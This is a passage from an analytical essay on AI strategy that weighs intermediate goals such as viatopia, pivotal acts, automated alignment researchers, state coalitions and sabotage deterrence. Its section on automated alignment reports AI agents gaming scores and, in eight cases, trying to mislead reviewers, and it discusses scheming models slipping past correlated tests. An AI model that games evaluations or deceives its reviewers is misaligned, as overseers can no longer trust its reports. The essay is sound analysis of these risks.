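Either reform alone does harm, though together they produce the best result.

Restraint by two rival AI developers could have the same structure. The next table uses invented numbers for how good each outcome is for the world.

| | Developer B holds back | Developer B does not |
|---|---|---|
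| **Developer A holds back** | 100 | 25 |
| **Developer A does not** | 25 | 40 |

If neither developer is holding back, a planner who persuades only one of them to hold back moves the world closer to the ideal but lowers its value from 40 to 25. The step could still be worthwhile if the other developer might follow. If the probability of that is *p*, the expected value is 25 + 75*p*, which is greater than 40 when *p* is above 20 percent.

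People dispute whether one-sided restraint is harmful. Karnofsky takes seriously the risk that careless companies would pull ahead, but thinks they could struggle to attract staff and customers, which would push them towards higher standards. If one-sided restraint were worth 50 instead of 25, each step would help and the problem would disappear.

In Valentini's examples, what people owe when others don't do their part also depends on circumstances. A wealthy woman whose neighbours give nothing to the poor should perhaps give more than her fair share, because each gift helps somebody. A man who protests alone against an unjust prison sentence may only bring hostility on himself. Valentini doubts that any single rule covers both cases.

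The theorem is a problem for planners who measure progress by counting how many features of the ideal are in place, and for those who fix the worst evil first without asking what other evils it was limiting. Sen's method still works as long as planners compare the whole situations that would result, rather than each reform in isolation.

### Gaus's rugged landscape

The philosopher Gerald Gaus turned the climbing comparison into a formal model in *The Tyranny of the Ideal* (2016). Gaus (2018) illustrates it with a society that assigns each of four areas of life to a market, a bureaucracy or a democratic vote. Four areas allow 81 possible societies, and ten would allow 59,049. The ideal in his example is a kind of market socialism.

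| Society | Public goods | Private goods | Incomes | Jobs | Justice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Today | Bureaucracy | Market | Market | Market | 50 |
| A step towards the ideal | Vote | Market | Market | Market | 40 |
| A step away from it | Bureaucracy | Market | Bureaucracy | Market | 60 |
| The ideal | Vote | Market | Vote | Vote | 100 |

Voting on public goods brings society closer to the ideal, but the rich may control the vote while incomes are still unequal. Letting officials set incomes could make incomes fairer, but it would create an expert elite and lead society away from self-government. Reformers therefore face what Gaus calls "The Choice" between the nearest improvement and the path to the ideal.

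How often The Choice arises depends on how much institutions affect one another. Gaus borrows a model from the biologist Stuart Kauffman, in which *N* is the number of parts in a system and *K* is the number of other parts that influence each one. When *K* is zero, improving one part always improves the whole by the same amount, and the landscape has a single peak. When *K* is *N* − 1, every part affects every other, so one cannot predict a society's score from those of its neighbours. Gaus argues that as *N* and *K* grow, The Choice becomes practically certain.

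He also argues that people understand societies similar to their own much better than very different ones. The ideal is usually very different, so its score of 100 is the least reliable number in the table. A society will probably revise its opinion of the ideal as it gets closer to it.

This makes pursuing the ideal risky. Suppose reformers accept the drop to 40, and society then either reaches an ideal that really is worth 100 or stays at 40. They would need more than a one in three chance of success to do better, on average, than the certain 60.

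Gaus's example depends on how one measures distance from the ideal. Today's society differs from the ideal in three areas, and so does the society that is supposedly further away. The second is further away only if bureaucracy is less like voting than a market is, which people could dispute. Räikkä (2017) replies that reformers can very often pursue local improvements and the ideal together, though he accepts that they sometimes have to choose. Wiens objects that the comparison with mountains takes the heights as given. Somebody has to justify those scores, and thinking about an ideal may reveal what should count towards them.

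Even so, the argument applies strongly to AI, because one developer's safety depends on what others do and nobody has experience of a society with superintelligence. Detailed designs for such a society deserve little weight in deciding what to do now. But a planner may still need a rough idea of the destination to notice when a reform would close off something much better.

### Whether anyone could recognise viatopia

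Gaus's point about knowledge also applies to viatopia, which would be an unfamiliar society with many interacting parts. To know that it was "on track for a near-best future", people would seem to need some idea of the best future. MacAskill answers that they can recognise a good position without knowing the destination, as the lost travellers do.

That answer is convincing for the separate ingredients, since a society with less risk of war and better public debate is probably in a better position whatever the best future turns out to be. It is less convincing for the claim that such a society will get close to the best future. *How hard to achieve is eutopia?* describes the value of the future as a product of many factors, so failure in any one could lose most of it. With ten equally important factors, a society that achieved 80 percent on each would get only 11 percent of the possible value,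 and it would need about 99 percent on each to reach 90 percent overall. A society could have everything on MacAskill's list and still be badly wrong about one factor, such as how to treat digital minds. He can reply that reflection and debate would correct the error, but this assumes that they lead people to the truth and that people then act on it.

*Liberalism Forever* (Goldstein and Salib, 2026) quotes MacAskill's formal definition of a viatopia as a society whose expected value is at least half that of a guaranteed best feasible future. This standard is demanding, since the present world would reach only about 8 percent on Forethought's illustrative figures, which MacAskill describes as close to his own views.

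The standard is surprisingly lax in another respect. A society with a 44 percent chance of extinction and a 56 percent chance of a future worth 90 percent would just pass (0.56 × 0.9 = 0.504). Yet MacAskill's own list includes very low catastrophic risk.

Goldstein and Salib object to defining viatopia by any threshold. In their example, a small group with good morals could seize power and try to create a viatopia worth 50 percent of the maximum, with a 20 percent chance of success. Alternatively, society could keep markets and democracy and be certain of achieving 45 percent. The coup has an expected value of only 10 percent, but it offers the only chance of a viatopia. This is a good argument against maximising the chance of viatopia. It does not refute viatopia as a description of what to look for, because a planner can use it that way and still choose the option with the highest expected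 value.

The concept is most useful for comparing policies. Planners can apply Sen's method by asking which of two policies would leave society better able to discover and correct its mistakes, without deciding whether either would produce a viatopia.

Sen criticized Rawls's focus on primary goods because a disabled person can do less with a given income than someone without a disability, so equal incomes may not give people equally good lives. The criticism also applies to societies, which differ in what they can do with their goods. Abundance and advanced technology could help one society choose its course, but in another a dictator could use them to strengthen his hold on power and prevent the society from changing course.

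### Conflicts among its parts

Some items on MacAskill's list conflict with others. Technological ability can raise catastrophic risk. Arrangements that are hard to overturn also exclude some futures, including those in which people would have good reason to overturn them. Constitutions have a milder form of this problem because they entrench procedures for making decisions and leave most outcomes open. MacAskill could adopt the same solution, but a procedure that gives one group a permanent advantage also determines outcomes, so planners would still have to decide which procedures to protect.

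The long reflection also conflicts with economic growth. At 3 percent a year, an economy becomes almost 370 times larger in 200 years. Goldstein and Salib argue that people could not calmly prepare for a transformation that was already happening, so a reflection lasting centuries might have to block even modest growth. If it allowed growth, they wonder how it would differ from the debates liberal societies have held for centuries.

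The best reply is that the long reflection would only need to delay irreversible steps, such as fixing society's values or settling other star systems. Economies could grow a great deal on Earth in the meantime. This is a much smaller demand, but still a hard one, because governments would have to agree on which steps are irreversible, and building superintelligence may be one of them.

People might also ask a superintelligent AI to do the reflecting, perhaps covering millions of years of human thought in an hour. Goldstein and Salib doubt that this would help. If people found the AI's conclusions strange, society could force everyone to obey them, which would be illiberal. Or the AI could argue for them in public like anybody else, and it might convince hardly anyone. Their doubt seems too strong for less surprising conclusions. An AI that found a factual error behind a moral dispute might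 persuade many people without any special power.

### Who would have to agree

A state from which society can steer is of little use if the most powerful people refuse to enter it. *Viatopia and Buy-In* (Arel, 2025) divides this problem into two parts. AI companies, governments and the public would have to accept a period of careful reflection before making large changes that are hard to reverse. They would then have to act on its conclusions.

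Arel is fairly optimistic. He argues that most people are content once they have enough, so the abundance from advanced AI could satisfy them without a race to use every resource. He is also encouraged that AI leaders including Sam Altman, Elon Musk and Demis Hassabis signed the 2017 Asilomar principles, which call for widely shared benefits and careful planning. The signatures are weak evidence, because signing a general statement requires almost nothing of a company. Arel also acknowledges that competition may push companies away from the public good.

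Governments face the same competition. Arel warns that a country that adopted viatopia alone might fall behind less restrained rivals, and so thinks viatopia would require international cooperation. It would then depend on some of the same agreements as an AI treaty. One advantage is that countries with different values could support it for different reasons, as long as each expected the future it wanted to remain possible.

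Charbel Raphael, commenting on MacAskill's essay, suggests combining local experiments with different societies, a budget for the most urgent problems, and viatopia as a shared culture. He sees the shared culture as the hardest part, since common values usually emerge from history rather than design. His counterexample is the United Nations Charter, which brought some alignment among countries without making them uniform.

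### Markets and democracy as an alternative

Goldstein and Salib think existing liberal institutions could guide society at least as well as anything new. Markets collect knowledge that no planner has, because people reveal what they want when they choose among goods at different prices. Elections correct mistakes even when voters know little about policy, because voters only have to notice that things are going badly and remove the government. Neither institution requires agreement on an end state. Goldstein and Salib allow that their approach may just be one version of viatopia.

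Goldstein and Salib compare today's pessimists to Marx, who identified real dangers in industrial capitalism but did not foresee how liberal societies would respond. Elected governments taxed, regulated and built welfare states, and the United States broke up Standard Oil. If AI replaces most workers, Goldstein and Salib expect voters to demand a share of the wealth.

The comparison is weaker if AI develops quickly. Industrial societies had generations to adjust, and Watney thinks societies may have only a few years to adjust to AI. Markets and elections also can correct mistakes only while people control them, or while AI systems with power of their own obey the law.

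In economic theory, a market under ideal conditions reaches an outcome that is efficient only in the sense that nobody can gain without somebody else losing. That outcome could still leave one person immensely rich and billions poor. Goldstein and Salib accept this and rely on democratic governments to redistribute wealth, control monopolies and charge companies for the harm they cause. Digital minds without money or votes would get little from markets or democratic governments, however much their welfare mattered.

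Goldstein and Salib would also change the institutions considerably. If anybody could create AI voters cheaply, whoever bought the most computing power could buy an election. They suggest limiting AI systems' share of the vote or their rate of reproduction, and putting these limits in constitutions so that an ordinary majority could not remove them. Their proposal must therefore balance stability against openness, as viatopia does.

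Choosing an intermediate goal still raises some questions about the destination. Goldstein and Salib measure success mainly by how well people's preferences are satisfied, and by that measure they see little danger in society's values becoming fixed. They concede that the danger would be greater if a good life depended on things such as friendship or art, whether or not people want them.

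## Waystations: what makes an intermediate state worth aiming for

Viatopia is an intermediate goal for a whole society, and it may be far away. Carlsmith lists, without ranking them, about ten nearer goals. They range from an AI system that can do alignment research to a coalition of states concerned about safety.

### What counts as a waystation

A waystation is a desirable state from which a good end state is easier to reach. A cure for cancer would be wonderful, but it would not by itself make superintelligence safer, so it would not be a waystation in this sense. Carlsmith adds that with a good waystation it is clear "why the path becomes much easier from there", so a planner should be able to explain both how to reach the waystation and how to proceed from it.

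Carlsmith also calls waystations "milestones", but it helps to keep the two apart. People also confuse waystations with proxy measures and pivotal acts.

| Term | Meaning | Example from the plan for chip verification |
|---|---|---|
| Waystation | A state from which a good end state is easier to reach | All major developers are holding back, and each can check on the others |
| Milestone | An observable event that shows how far a plan has got | Governments sign the treaty |
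| Proxy measure | A number that stands in for something harder to observe | The share of AI chips that inspectors can account for |
| Pivotal act | One decisive action that secures the world | A developer uses its AI to disable every rival's chips |

Governments could pass the milestone of signing the treaty without reaching the waystation, because one of them could still be training a dangerous system in secret. The proxy, the share of chips that inspectors can account for, could also mislead them. If inspectors get credit for raising that share, they will probably start with the chips that are easiest to find, and the share could reach 95 percent while the hidden 5 percent is enough for a dangerous project.

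### Comparing two waystations

A planner who aims at a waystation may not get there, so its value depends on what happens in both cases:

V = p × s + (1 − p) × f

Here *p* is the chance of reaching the waystation, *s* is the chance of a good end state from there, and *f* is the chance of a good end state after a failed attempt. The next table compares two invented waystations.

| | Chance of getting there (*p*) | Good end state if reached (*s*) | Good end state if missed (*f*) | Total (*V*) |
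|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waystation A | 0.3 | 0.8 | 0.3 | 0.45 |
| Waystation B | 0.7 | 0.5 | 0.2 | 0.41 |
| Waystation A, if failure does more damage | 0.3 | 0.8 | 0.2 | 0.38 |

A is the better target in the first comparison, although attempts at it usually fail. If a failed attempt left a 20 percent chance of a good end state instead of 30 percent, B would be the better target. The two are equally good targets when that chance is about 24 percent.

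For a long shot like A, the consequences of failure matter more than how good success would be. Changing *f* by ten percentage points changes A's total by 0.07, because A is more likely to fail than succeed, while the same change in *s* changes it by only 0.03. But advocates of ambitious plans tend to describe *s*, how good things would be if the plan worked.

Planners also need to know the chance of a good end state if nobody tries for either waystation. If that chance is 40 percent, an attempt at A in its more damaging version lowers it to 38 percent, and an attempt at B raises it only to 41 percent.

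A small funder usually can't decide whether an attempt takes place and can only make success slightly more likely. Each percentage point added to *p* is worth *s* − *f*, which is 0.5 points for A and 0.3 for B. In the version where failure does more damage, the figure for A rises to 0.6. A funder could therefore reasonably wish that nobody had started on A and still pay to help it succeed.

In practice, all these numbers are guesses. A's lead over B in the first comparison disappears if A's chance of success is 22 percent rather than 30. The rule is more useful for finding which guess a decision depends on than for producing a final score.

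### Tests for a waystation

The rule suggests six things to ask about any candidate.

| Test | Question | What it affects |
|---|---|---|
| Reachability | How likely is the attempt to succeed? | *p* |
| Duration | Will the state last until the next step is complete? | *s* |
| Next step | How much easier does the rest of the path become? | *s* |
| Failure | What does an unsuccessful attempt leave behind? | *f* |
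| Learning | What will planners find out on the way, and how soon? | *s* and *f* |
| Cost | What else could the same money, people and political support have achieved? | The alternatives |

Planners easily forget to consider how long a waystation will last. If people need ten years at waystation A to prepare the next step, and the state has a 10 percent chance of collapsing each year, it has only a 35 percent chance of lasting long enough. If a collapse leaves the world no better off than a failed attempt, A's total falls from 0.45 to 0.35.

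Learning matters because an attempt that fails early leaves time for another, and because people may believe they have reached a waystation when they haven't. An unnoticed failure is worse than an obvious one, since people take the next step as if it were safe. If half of the failures at B went unnoticed and left no chance of a good end state, B's total would fall from 0.41 to 0.38.

### Pivotal acts

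Yudkowsky makes the best-known case for planning around one decisive act. In *AGI Ruin* (2022), he argues that AI chips are everywhere and knowledge of algorithms keeps spreading, so two years after one developer becomes able to destroy the world, five others will be able to as well. He argues that it wouldn't help for the first developer to only build a harmless system, because such a system, like a sponge, wouldn't prevent a careless company from catching up and destroying the world six months later.

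The first developer must therefore use its AI to stop all the others. Yudkowsky's usual example is burning all the world's graphics processors, the chips that run most AI. He uses this example to show roughly how powerful the AI would have to be, and does not propose doing it. He also argues that there is no "weak" pivotal act, meaning one that an AI could carry out without being powerful enough to be dangerous. If a safe and easy action could stop every other project, people could take it today.

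The alignment researcher Paul Christiano disagrees in *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer* (2022). He thinks aligned AI systems could greatly reduce the danger without any single decisive act. They could speed up alignment research, demonstrate convincingly how dangerous unaligned AI is, and use up the opportunities a rogue AI would need to grow quickly. Christiano also objects to the power a pivotal act requires. A company that could destroy everyone's chips could also dictate a new world order, so states would correctly see it as a threat to their existence. He expects them to respond strongly, and thinks Yudkowsky underestimates how hard it would be to prepare such an act in secret.

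Andrew Critch, another AI researcher, is more concerned with the years before the act. In *"Pivotal Act" Intentions* (2022) he argues that merely planning to shut down all rivals does harm. The project has to hire people who accept a hostile attitude to the rest of the world. Other institutions will not want to work with them, and as the team grows its members will begin to distrust each other. Staff who leave will tell competitors about the plan, and the competitors will fear for their property and perhaps their safety, and will race harder. If the team builds a powerful system, its members will feel pressure to use it before somebody stops them.

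Critch accepts that humanity should have emergency means of destroying hardware that runs an out-of-control AI, but he doesn't want AI developers to plan to build them. His second essay, *Pivotal outcomes and pivotal processes* (2022), separates the outcome from the act. In his example, the internet becomes much more secure and includes a network of devices that can disable computers running rogue AI with an electromagnetic pulse. One company could impose this on the world, or many states and companies could each build part of it. Critch thinks the second way is safer because it happens gradually and alarms fewer people.

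Yudkowsky replied in the comments that the proposal sounds less frightening only because it is vague. He asked who would run the devices, how they would monitor every computer in the world, and what would happen to countries that refused. Another reader objected that Critch had listed the difficulties of acting alone without showing that getting the major governments to act together would be easier. Critch answered that nobody can judge the act apart from the intentions that lead up to it. Both objections seem right. Any process that reliably prevents dangerous AI everywhere will need monitoring and enforcement, whoever carries it out. But neither objection addresses Critch's point that a company that plans to act alone makes the race more dangerous, even if it never acts.

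Carlsmith objects that talk of an act that "saves" the world assumes the world is otherwise doomed, which he does not take for granted. He also objects that it makes people look for a single large action, when many small ones by many people could add up to the same improvement.

The first complaint concerns the chance of a good end state without a pivotal act, which decides whether attempting one is worthwhile. Suppose an attempt has a 10 percent chance of success, and the chance of a good end state is 90 percent if it succeeds and 2 percent if it fails. The overall chance of a good end state is then about 11 percent. The attempt would roughly double the chance for somebody who otherwise puts it at 5 percent, but greatly reduce it for somebody who otherwise puts it at 50 percent.

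Even a pessimist should compare a pivotal act with other plans that are unlikely to succeed. Christiano concedes that a strict policy on powerful computers would be an unusual success by historical standards, but he still thinks it is much more likely than Yudkowsky thinks survival is overall. If he is right, planning around a pivotal act makes sense only for people who have almost given up on both governments and alignment.

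One commenter on the second essay suspected that people who think a pivotal act may be necessary keep quiet about it, and wanted them to publicly assign probabilities and compare fallback plans. That would improve on either side's general arguments, since the disagreement is largely about probabilities.

### An automated alignment researcher

This is the waystation that interests Carlsmith most. OpenAI's former "superalignment" team also aimed for it, planning to build a roughly human-level alignment researcher and then run it on vast amounts of computing power. The amount of safety research would then depend mostly on computing power rather than on the number of trained human researchers.

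There is now strong evidence that AI can do some of this work. Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* describes an experiment in which a weak AI model taught a stronger one, as a stand-in for people supervising superhuman AI. Two human researchers spent seven days improving the teaching method and recovered 23 percent of the gap between the weak teacher and the strong model's full ability. Anthropic's AI agents then worked for five more days, costing about $18,000, and recovered 97 percent. The gain may have been specific to the experiment, because the results then "vanished in production", according to the headline of The Decoder's *Claude beat human researchers on an alignment task*.

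*Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, August 2026) reports a broader test, covering ten kinds of bad behaviour that researchers can already measure, including deception, giving in to users' false beliefs, and obeying disguised harmful requests. For each one, five AI agents worked in parallel for up to 48 hours. They read the literature, proposed ways to retrain a small AI model, tried them out, and shared the results. The agents never saw the test questions, and a separate evaluator did the scoring.

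The best methods closed between 26 and 96 percent of the gap between the original model's score and a perfect one. They also improved behaviour on a test the agents had not been working towards, and on models up to 4.7 times larger. For seven of the ten behaviours, Chen and colleagues also asked 28 experienced researchers for ideas, giving each up to eight hours. On average, the agents overtook the best human idea after about six hours. The comparison gave the agents an advantage, because they could try well over a hundred methods while the people could not revise their ideas after seeing results. But an agent costs about $4 an hour and a researcher $150, so a developer might prefer the agents even if they were somewhat worse.

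In another trial, an agent retrained an early version of a slightly more capable Anthropic model. The agent used only about 2,400 training examples and closed 65 percent of the safety gap, compared with 72 percent for the company's full training process. This trial is closer to what the plan requires, since the system has to improve its own successors.

All of this concerns problems that have a good test, a limit made clear in the narrower title of another version of the paper, *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures*. Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026) argue in *Automated alignment is harder than you think* that the most important tasks have no such test. Researchers can't safely put a very powerful AI in a position to do serious harm and watch what it does, so they have to rely on proxies, such as honesty tests, and judge how much these reveal about the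 real danger.

They also have to combine many pieces of evidence whose errors may be related. If three tests each miss a scheming AI 10 percent of the time and their errors are independent, all three will miss it only once in a thousand cases. But if they all fail for the same reason, they will miss it once in ten, and a safety report that assumes independence will understate the risk a hundredfold. Bowkis and colleagues expect AI researchers to make this problem worse, because copies of one model share blind spots.

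Human researchers make mistakes too, but Bowkis and colleagues expect an AI's mistakes to be harder to catch. Training on human approval removes only the errors that people notice. Reviewers also wouldn't think to look for some of the errors an AI would make. For example, an AI agent might name a file "scheming_test.py", revealing to the model being examined that it is taking a test.

Christiano argues that checking a solution is much easier than finding one in nearly every field. Bowkis and colleagues reply, in effect, that this depends on being able to find mistakes by trying things out. Physicists widely believed in the ether, a substance that supposedly carried light waves, until experiments and a better theory led them to abandon it. But developers might discover an alignment mistake only after deploying the system. The reply is convincing for judgements about whether an AI is safe overall,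 but much of the work leading up to those judgements, such as writing code or running experiments, is as easy to check as Christiano says.

Cotton-Barratt (2026) concludes in *Three types of automated alignment work* that planners need not hurry the automation of experimental research, which will happen anyway because the work takes nearly the same skills as research that makes AI more capable. Conceptual research, which includes deciding what to measure, is harder to automate because it lacks a clear signal of progress. He treats making a particular system more aligned as a third kind of work, closer to engineering than to science. For now, people who design good measures of alignment would be a valuable complement to agents that are good at raising scores.

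By late 2026, developers have reached part of this waystation. They have AI that can improve measured behaviour, but not AI that can reliably judge whether a new system is safe. The plan is also circular unless people can trust the first AI researcher. This waystation is more reachable than any other candidate here, but whether it would last is more doubtful, because each new generation of AI needs new safety work. Chen and colleagues point out that their agents could test a method in about half an hour, whereas some failures may appear only after an AI has been working for days, so alignment could improve more slowly than capability. The main danger is a failure that nobody notices. Monitors found cheating in 39 of the agents' 1,601 methods. Most were attempts to get a better score by luck, but in eight cases an agent tried to mislead the reviewer. The researchers note that their agents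 were not trying very hard to avoid detection.

### Enhanced human intelligence

Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, two leaders of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), believe that humanity should first enhance human intelligence, for example by "uploading" people's minds to computers, and leave alignment to the smarter people who result, according to the *MIRI 2024 Mission and Strategy Update*. In a comment on the update, a reader quotes Yudkowsky as doubting that civilization as it stands would solve alignment even with 30 to 50 years of hard work.

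The plan is appealing because enhanced people would start with human motives, which nobody yet knows how to give an AI. Brain emulation, a computer simulation detailed enough to preserve a person's abilities and character, would also share some of AI's practical advantages, including speed. An emulated researcher running 10,000 times faster than a biological brain would do more than 800 years of thinking in a month. Genetic enhancement and devices that connect brains to computers would not offer this speed, because they still rely on biological brains.

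Carlsmith doubts that human motives are as reassuring as they sound. People are mostly safe to live with because others can restrain them, and history does not show that people routinely refuse power when they have a good chance of seizing it. An emulated person who could outthink everyone else would have such a chance. Developers can also deliberately shape an AI's motives and try to make it accept correction or shutdown, both of which people tend to resist. These doubts lower the value of reaching this waystation, but probably not by much if the first enhanced people are only somewhat cleverer than today's best scientists, since others could still restrain them.

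Time is a greater obstacle. A gene-editing researcher commenting on *Then maybe we should enhance human intelligence* reported significant progress within a year, including more efficient ways to edit genes, but called the work slow. Another commenter described genetic engineering of embryos as a hope "on the scale of decades". Even a child born with edited genes in 2027 would not turn 20 until 2047. Brain emulation is further away. In 2024 the FlyWire consortium published a complete wiring diagram of an adult fruit fly's brain, which has about 140,000 neurons. A human brain has about 86 billion, and a wiring diagram alone does not show how each connection behaves.

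MIRI's leaders accept this and would first seek a global pause that lasts long enough. Without one, the chance of getting there before superintelligence is very small. But a failed attempt would do little damage, and the research has medical uses. Funding this work is therefore mainly a bet that somebody else will obtain the pause. The gene-editing researcher similarly says it would be a shame to get a pause and have no plan for using it.

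### A safety-minded coalition of states

A coalition of countries could set common safety standards, share research, and deny chips to developers who ignore the rules. Its members would also be under less pressure to race, at least against one another.

Carlsmith suggests that the "entente" proposed by Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, might count as an example. In his 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace*, Amodei describes a coalition of democracies that secures the supply of chips, develops AI quickly, and keeps key technology from its adversaries. The coalition would use AI to gain military superiority and offer a share of the benefits to countries that support it, which would give more and more states a reason to join.

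A coalition can be powerful without being careful. Amodei's version depends on staying ahead, and its members would risk losing their lead whenever they slowed down for safety. Countries outside it would have reason to fear it, much as Critch expects companies to fear a rival that plans a pivotal act. If it broke down after some years of rapid development, the world would have more powerful AI and more hostile governments. A coalition that began with safety standards and admitted rivals from the start would do much less damage if it broke down, but it would be harder to form.

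No such coalition exists in late 2026. AI safety institutes from nine countries and the European Union first met as a network in November 2024, but the network has no power to stop a developer. At the Paris AI summit in February 2025, the United States and Britain refused to sign the joint declaration. By the spring of 2026 the US administration openly opposed "AI safety", so a coalition that includes the United States, which has the leading developers, looks unlikely in the short term. Smaller steps could still be useful, because shared tests and working relationships between officials would last even if the larger project failed.

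### Mutual threats of sabotage

In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang propose a waystation for states that don't trust each other. They call it "mutual assured AI malfunction", after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction. If one state tried to gain sole control of superintelligence, its rivals would sabotage the project. They could begin with spying and covert hacking, then attack power plants or data centres if necessary. Since every state would expect this, none would have much reason to try.

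The proposal scores well on reachability because it requires neither friendship nor a treaty. According to the proposal, the great powers are already in this position, since a large data centre is hard to hide and easy to damage. It calls for governments to make the arrangement more stable by stating clearly what would provoke an attack and by building data centres away from cities.

Deterrence by sabotage works less well if the prize is large. A government that expects success to be worth ten times the cost of its project would still gain on average from trying, unless rivals could stop it more than 90 percent of the time. That is a demanding standard, because rivals would have to notice the decisive project in time. This is harder than spotting a nuclear missile launch, since progress in AI may come from better algorithms that satellites can't detect. A developer with copies of its model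 in several places could also recover from an attack on one of them.

Even an imperfect threat of sabotage could delay a reckless project. But a misjudged attack could start a war between nuclear powers, so failure might be worse than at any other waystation. The stand-off also contributes nothing to safety research, and the time it gives people helps only if they use it. In late 2026 it is at most an informal threat. Neither the United States nor China has declared which AI projects it would sabotage, which makes the threat a poor deterrent.

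### A limit to tool-like AI

Anthony Aguirre would let AI become very capable without letting it become a general agent. In *Keep the Future Human* (2025), he says the danger comes from combining three properties: high intelligence, generality and autonomy. Systems with only one or two of them could keep improving. A program that predicts protein shapes, for example, can outperform every human biologist at that task but do nothing else. Aguirre would limit the computing power available to any one system and make developers strictly liable for harm done by systems that combine all three properties.

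Carlsmith classes this as a moratorium on particular kinds of AI. It should be easier to get than a complete pause, because companies could keep selling most of what customers want. It also follows the sensible engineering principle that a potentially dangerous AI should be no more powerful than its job requires, which one commenter on *"Pivotal Act" Intentions* compares to the permissions on a phone.

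Yudkowsky's *AGI Ruin* predates the proposal but raises two objections that apply to it. First, a country that uses only safe tools does not stop another from building an agent, so the limit has to cover everyone. Second, an AI's abilities do not stay within the limits its designers intend. An AI that has learned to drive red cars, for example, can also drive blue ones. This second objection is weaker against a narrow system trained on specialised data than against a general one that its developer has merely told to behave like a tool. A user can easily turn a general question-answering model into an agent with a simple program that feeds its answers back to it and lets it act on them.

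The waystation has also become harder to reach. The agents that Chen and colleagues tested ran on an ordinary commercial model, and they planned experiments, wrote code and learned from one another's results with no human direction. A limit that would once have stopped developers from building a system would now take that system away from its users. Governments could still set the limit above today's agents and below the level at which AI could evade human control, but they would need to know where that level is. If they guessed too high, they would wrongly believe that they had reached the waystation and were safe.

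## How waystations depend on one another

Most of the waystations above depend on others. Enhancing human intelligence would require a long pause in AI development. A limit on AI agents has to cover every country, and enforcing it would probably require a coalition. A planner who treats these goals as independent may fund one that is useless without another, or pursue them in an order that requires undoing earlier work.

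### Six kinds of dependency

| Relation | Example |
|---|---|
| Necessary for | Nobody can run thousands of AI researchers at once without a great deal of computing power. |
| Sufficient for | Shutting down every large computing cluster would stop the training of frontier models, at least until algorithms improve. |
| Makes easier | Good tests for deception help researchers to make AI more honest, though they could make some progress without them. |
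| Must come before | A developer has to secure its computers before it trains a dangerous model, because security is little use after a theft. |
| Can replace | Inspectors in data centres could do some of the work of monitoring devices built into chips. |
| Gets in the way of | A race for military superiority makes rivals less willing to sign a treaty. |

A condition can be necessary without having to come before the others. A verified pause needs both willing governments and a working method of verification, but either could come first. A condition is no longer necessary if something else can take its place. If inspectors can replace monitoring devices, a pause requires at least one of the two, but neither in particular.

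Planners easily mistake a helpful condition for a necessary one, and may then abandon a plan that could still work. They can also treat a waystation as sufficient and forget what else has to be in place, as when a government signs a treaty that no one can enforce.

### Drawing the dependencies

A graph makes these relations easier to check. In an AND/OR graph, a goal marked AND needs all of its branches, while a goal marked OR needs only one. Here is a simple graph for a verified pause:

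```
Verified pause (AND)
├─ Governments are willing
├─ Every major developer is covered
└─ Verification works (OR)
   ├─ Monitoring devices in chips (AND)
   │  ├─ Researchers finish the design
   │  └─ Data centres install the new chips
   └─ Inspectors in data centres
```

Suppose the chances are 50 percent for willing governments, 70 percent for full coverage, 60 percent for a finished chip design, 50 percent for installation once the design exists, and 40 percent for inspectors. If these conditions are otherwise independent, verification has a 58 percent chance of working and the whole pause has a 20 percent chance. Raising the chance of willing governments by 10 percentage points would add about 4 points to that total. Raising the chance of a finished chip design by the same amount would add only 1, because the design must also be installed, and inspectors may make it unnecessary.

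The graph leaves out relations between branches. For example, working verification might make governments more willing, which would make the design worth more than 1 point. Planners can draw such links as extra arrows, but they then have to estimate the chances together instead of multiplying separate numbers.

### Landmarks and the order of subgoals

In automated planning, the branch of AI research on programs that find sequences of actions, a landmark is a fact that is true at some point in every sequence that reaches the goal (Hoffmann, Porteous and Sebastia, *Ordered Landmarks in Planning*, 2011). A landmark can also combine several facts (*The More the Merrier?!*, 2020). In the graph above, "monitoring devices or inspectors" is a landmark for a verified pause, although neither is a landmark alone.

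A landmark is a point that every successful plan must pass through, though unlike a waystation, it may do little to make the rest of the path easier. A global pause is a waystation but probably not a landmark, since humanity might succeed without one if alignment turns out to be easy. Work on a landmark is attractive because it is progress on every plan that could still succeed.

Such claims need strong evidence, however, because showing that something is a landmark means ruling out every path that avoids it, including paths nobody has thought of. Hoffmann and colleagues prove that deciding whether a fact is a landmark is, in general, as hard as deciding whether any plan exists. They also point out that if a task has no solution, every fact counts as a landmark, because there is no successful plan to serve as a counterexample. Somebody who sees no way to survive superintelligence can therefore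 call almost anything a necessary condition, which makes the label uninformative.

Landmarks also have an order. In a *necessary* order, one fact has to be true immediately before another can become true. In a *reasonable* order, a planner could reach the later fact first but would then have to undo it to reach the earlier one. *The LAMA Planner* (2014) describes a program that looks for reasonable orders partly by checking whether two facts are incompatible.

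The Sussman anomaly, named after the computer scientist Gerald Sussman, is the standard example of subgoals undoing each other. Block C sits on block A, and block B is beside them on a table. The goal is a tower with A on B and B on C, and the planner may move only one block at a time.

- If the planner first gets A onto B, by moving C to the table and then A onto B, it has to take A off again before it can put B on C.
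- If it first puts B on C, A is still at the bottom of the pile, so it has to take B off again to reach A.

The solution is to interleave the steps of the two subgoals. The planner starts the first subgoal by moving C to the table, completes the second by putting B on C, and then finishes the first by putting A on B.

A coalition of democracies that first wins military superiority in AI and then invites its rivals to join could face the same problem. The rivals may refuse to join until the coalition gives up some of that superiority. Negotiating while the lead is still small might avoid this. But the 1946 dispute over whether inspections or nuclear disarmament should come first showed that steps can't always be combined.

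Hoffmann and colleagues tested their method by giving planning programs a few landmarks at a time instead of the whole task. Across eight kinds of problem, this made one program consistently faster and helped another in about half of them, though the plans were usually slightly longer. So breaking a task into landmarks works, provided the planner also gets their order roughly right.

### Conditions in a row and conditions side by side

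If a plan needs eight independent conditions to hold, and each has a 90 percent chance, the plan's chance of success is only 43 percent (0.9 to the power of 8).

Alternatives raise a plan's chance of success. If any one of three independent fallbacks would be enough, and each has a 40 percent chance of working, the chance that all three fail is 0.6³, or about 22 percent. The plan therefore has about a 78 percent chance of success, although each fallback alone would probably fail.

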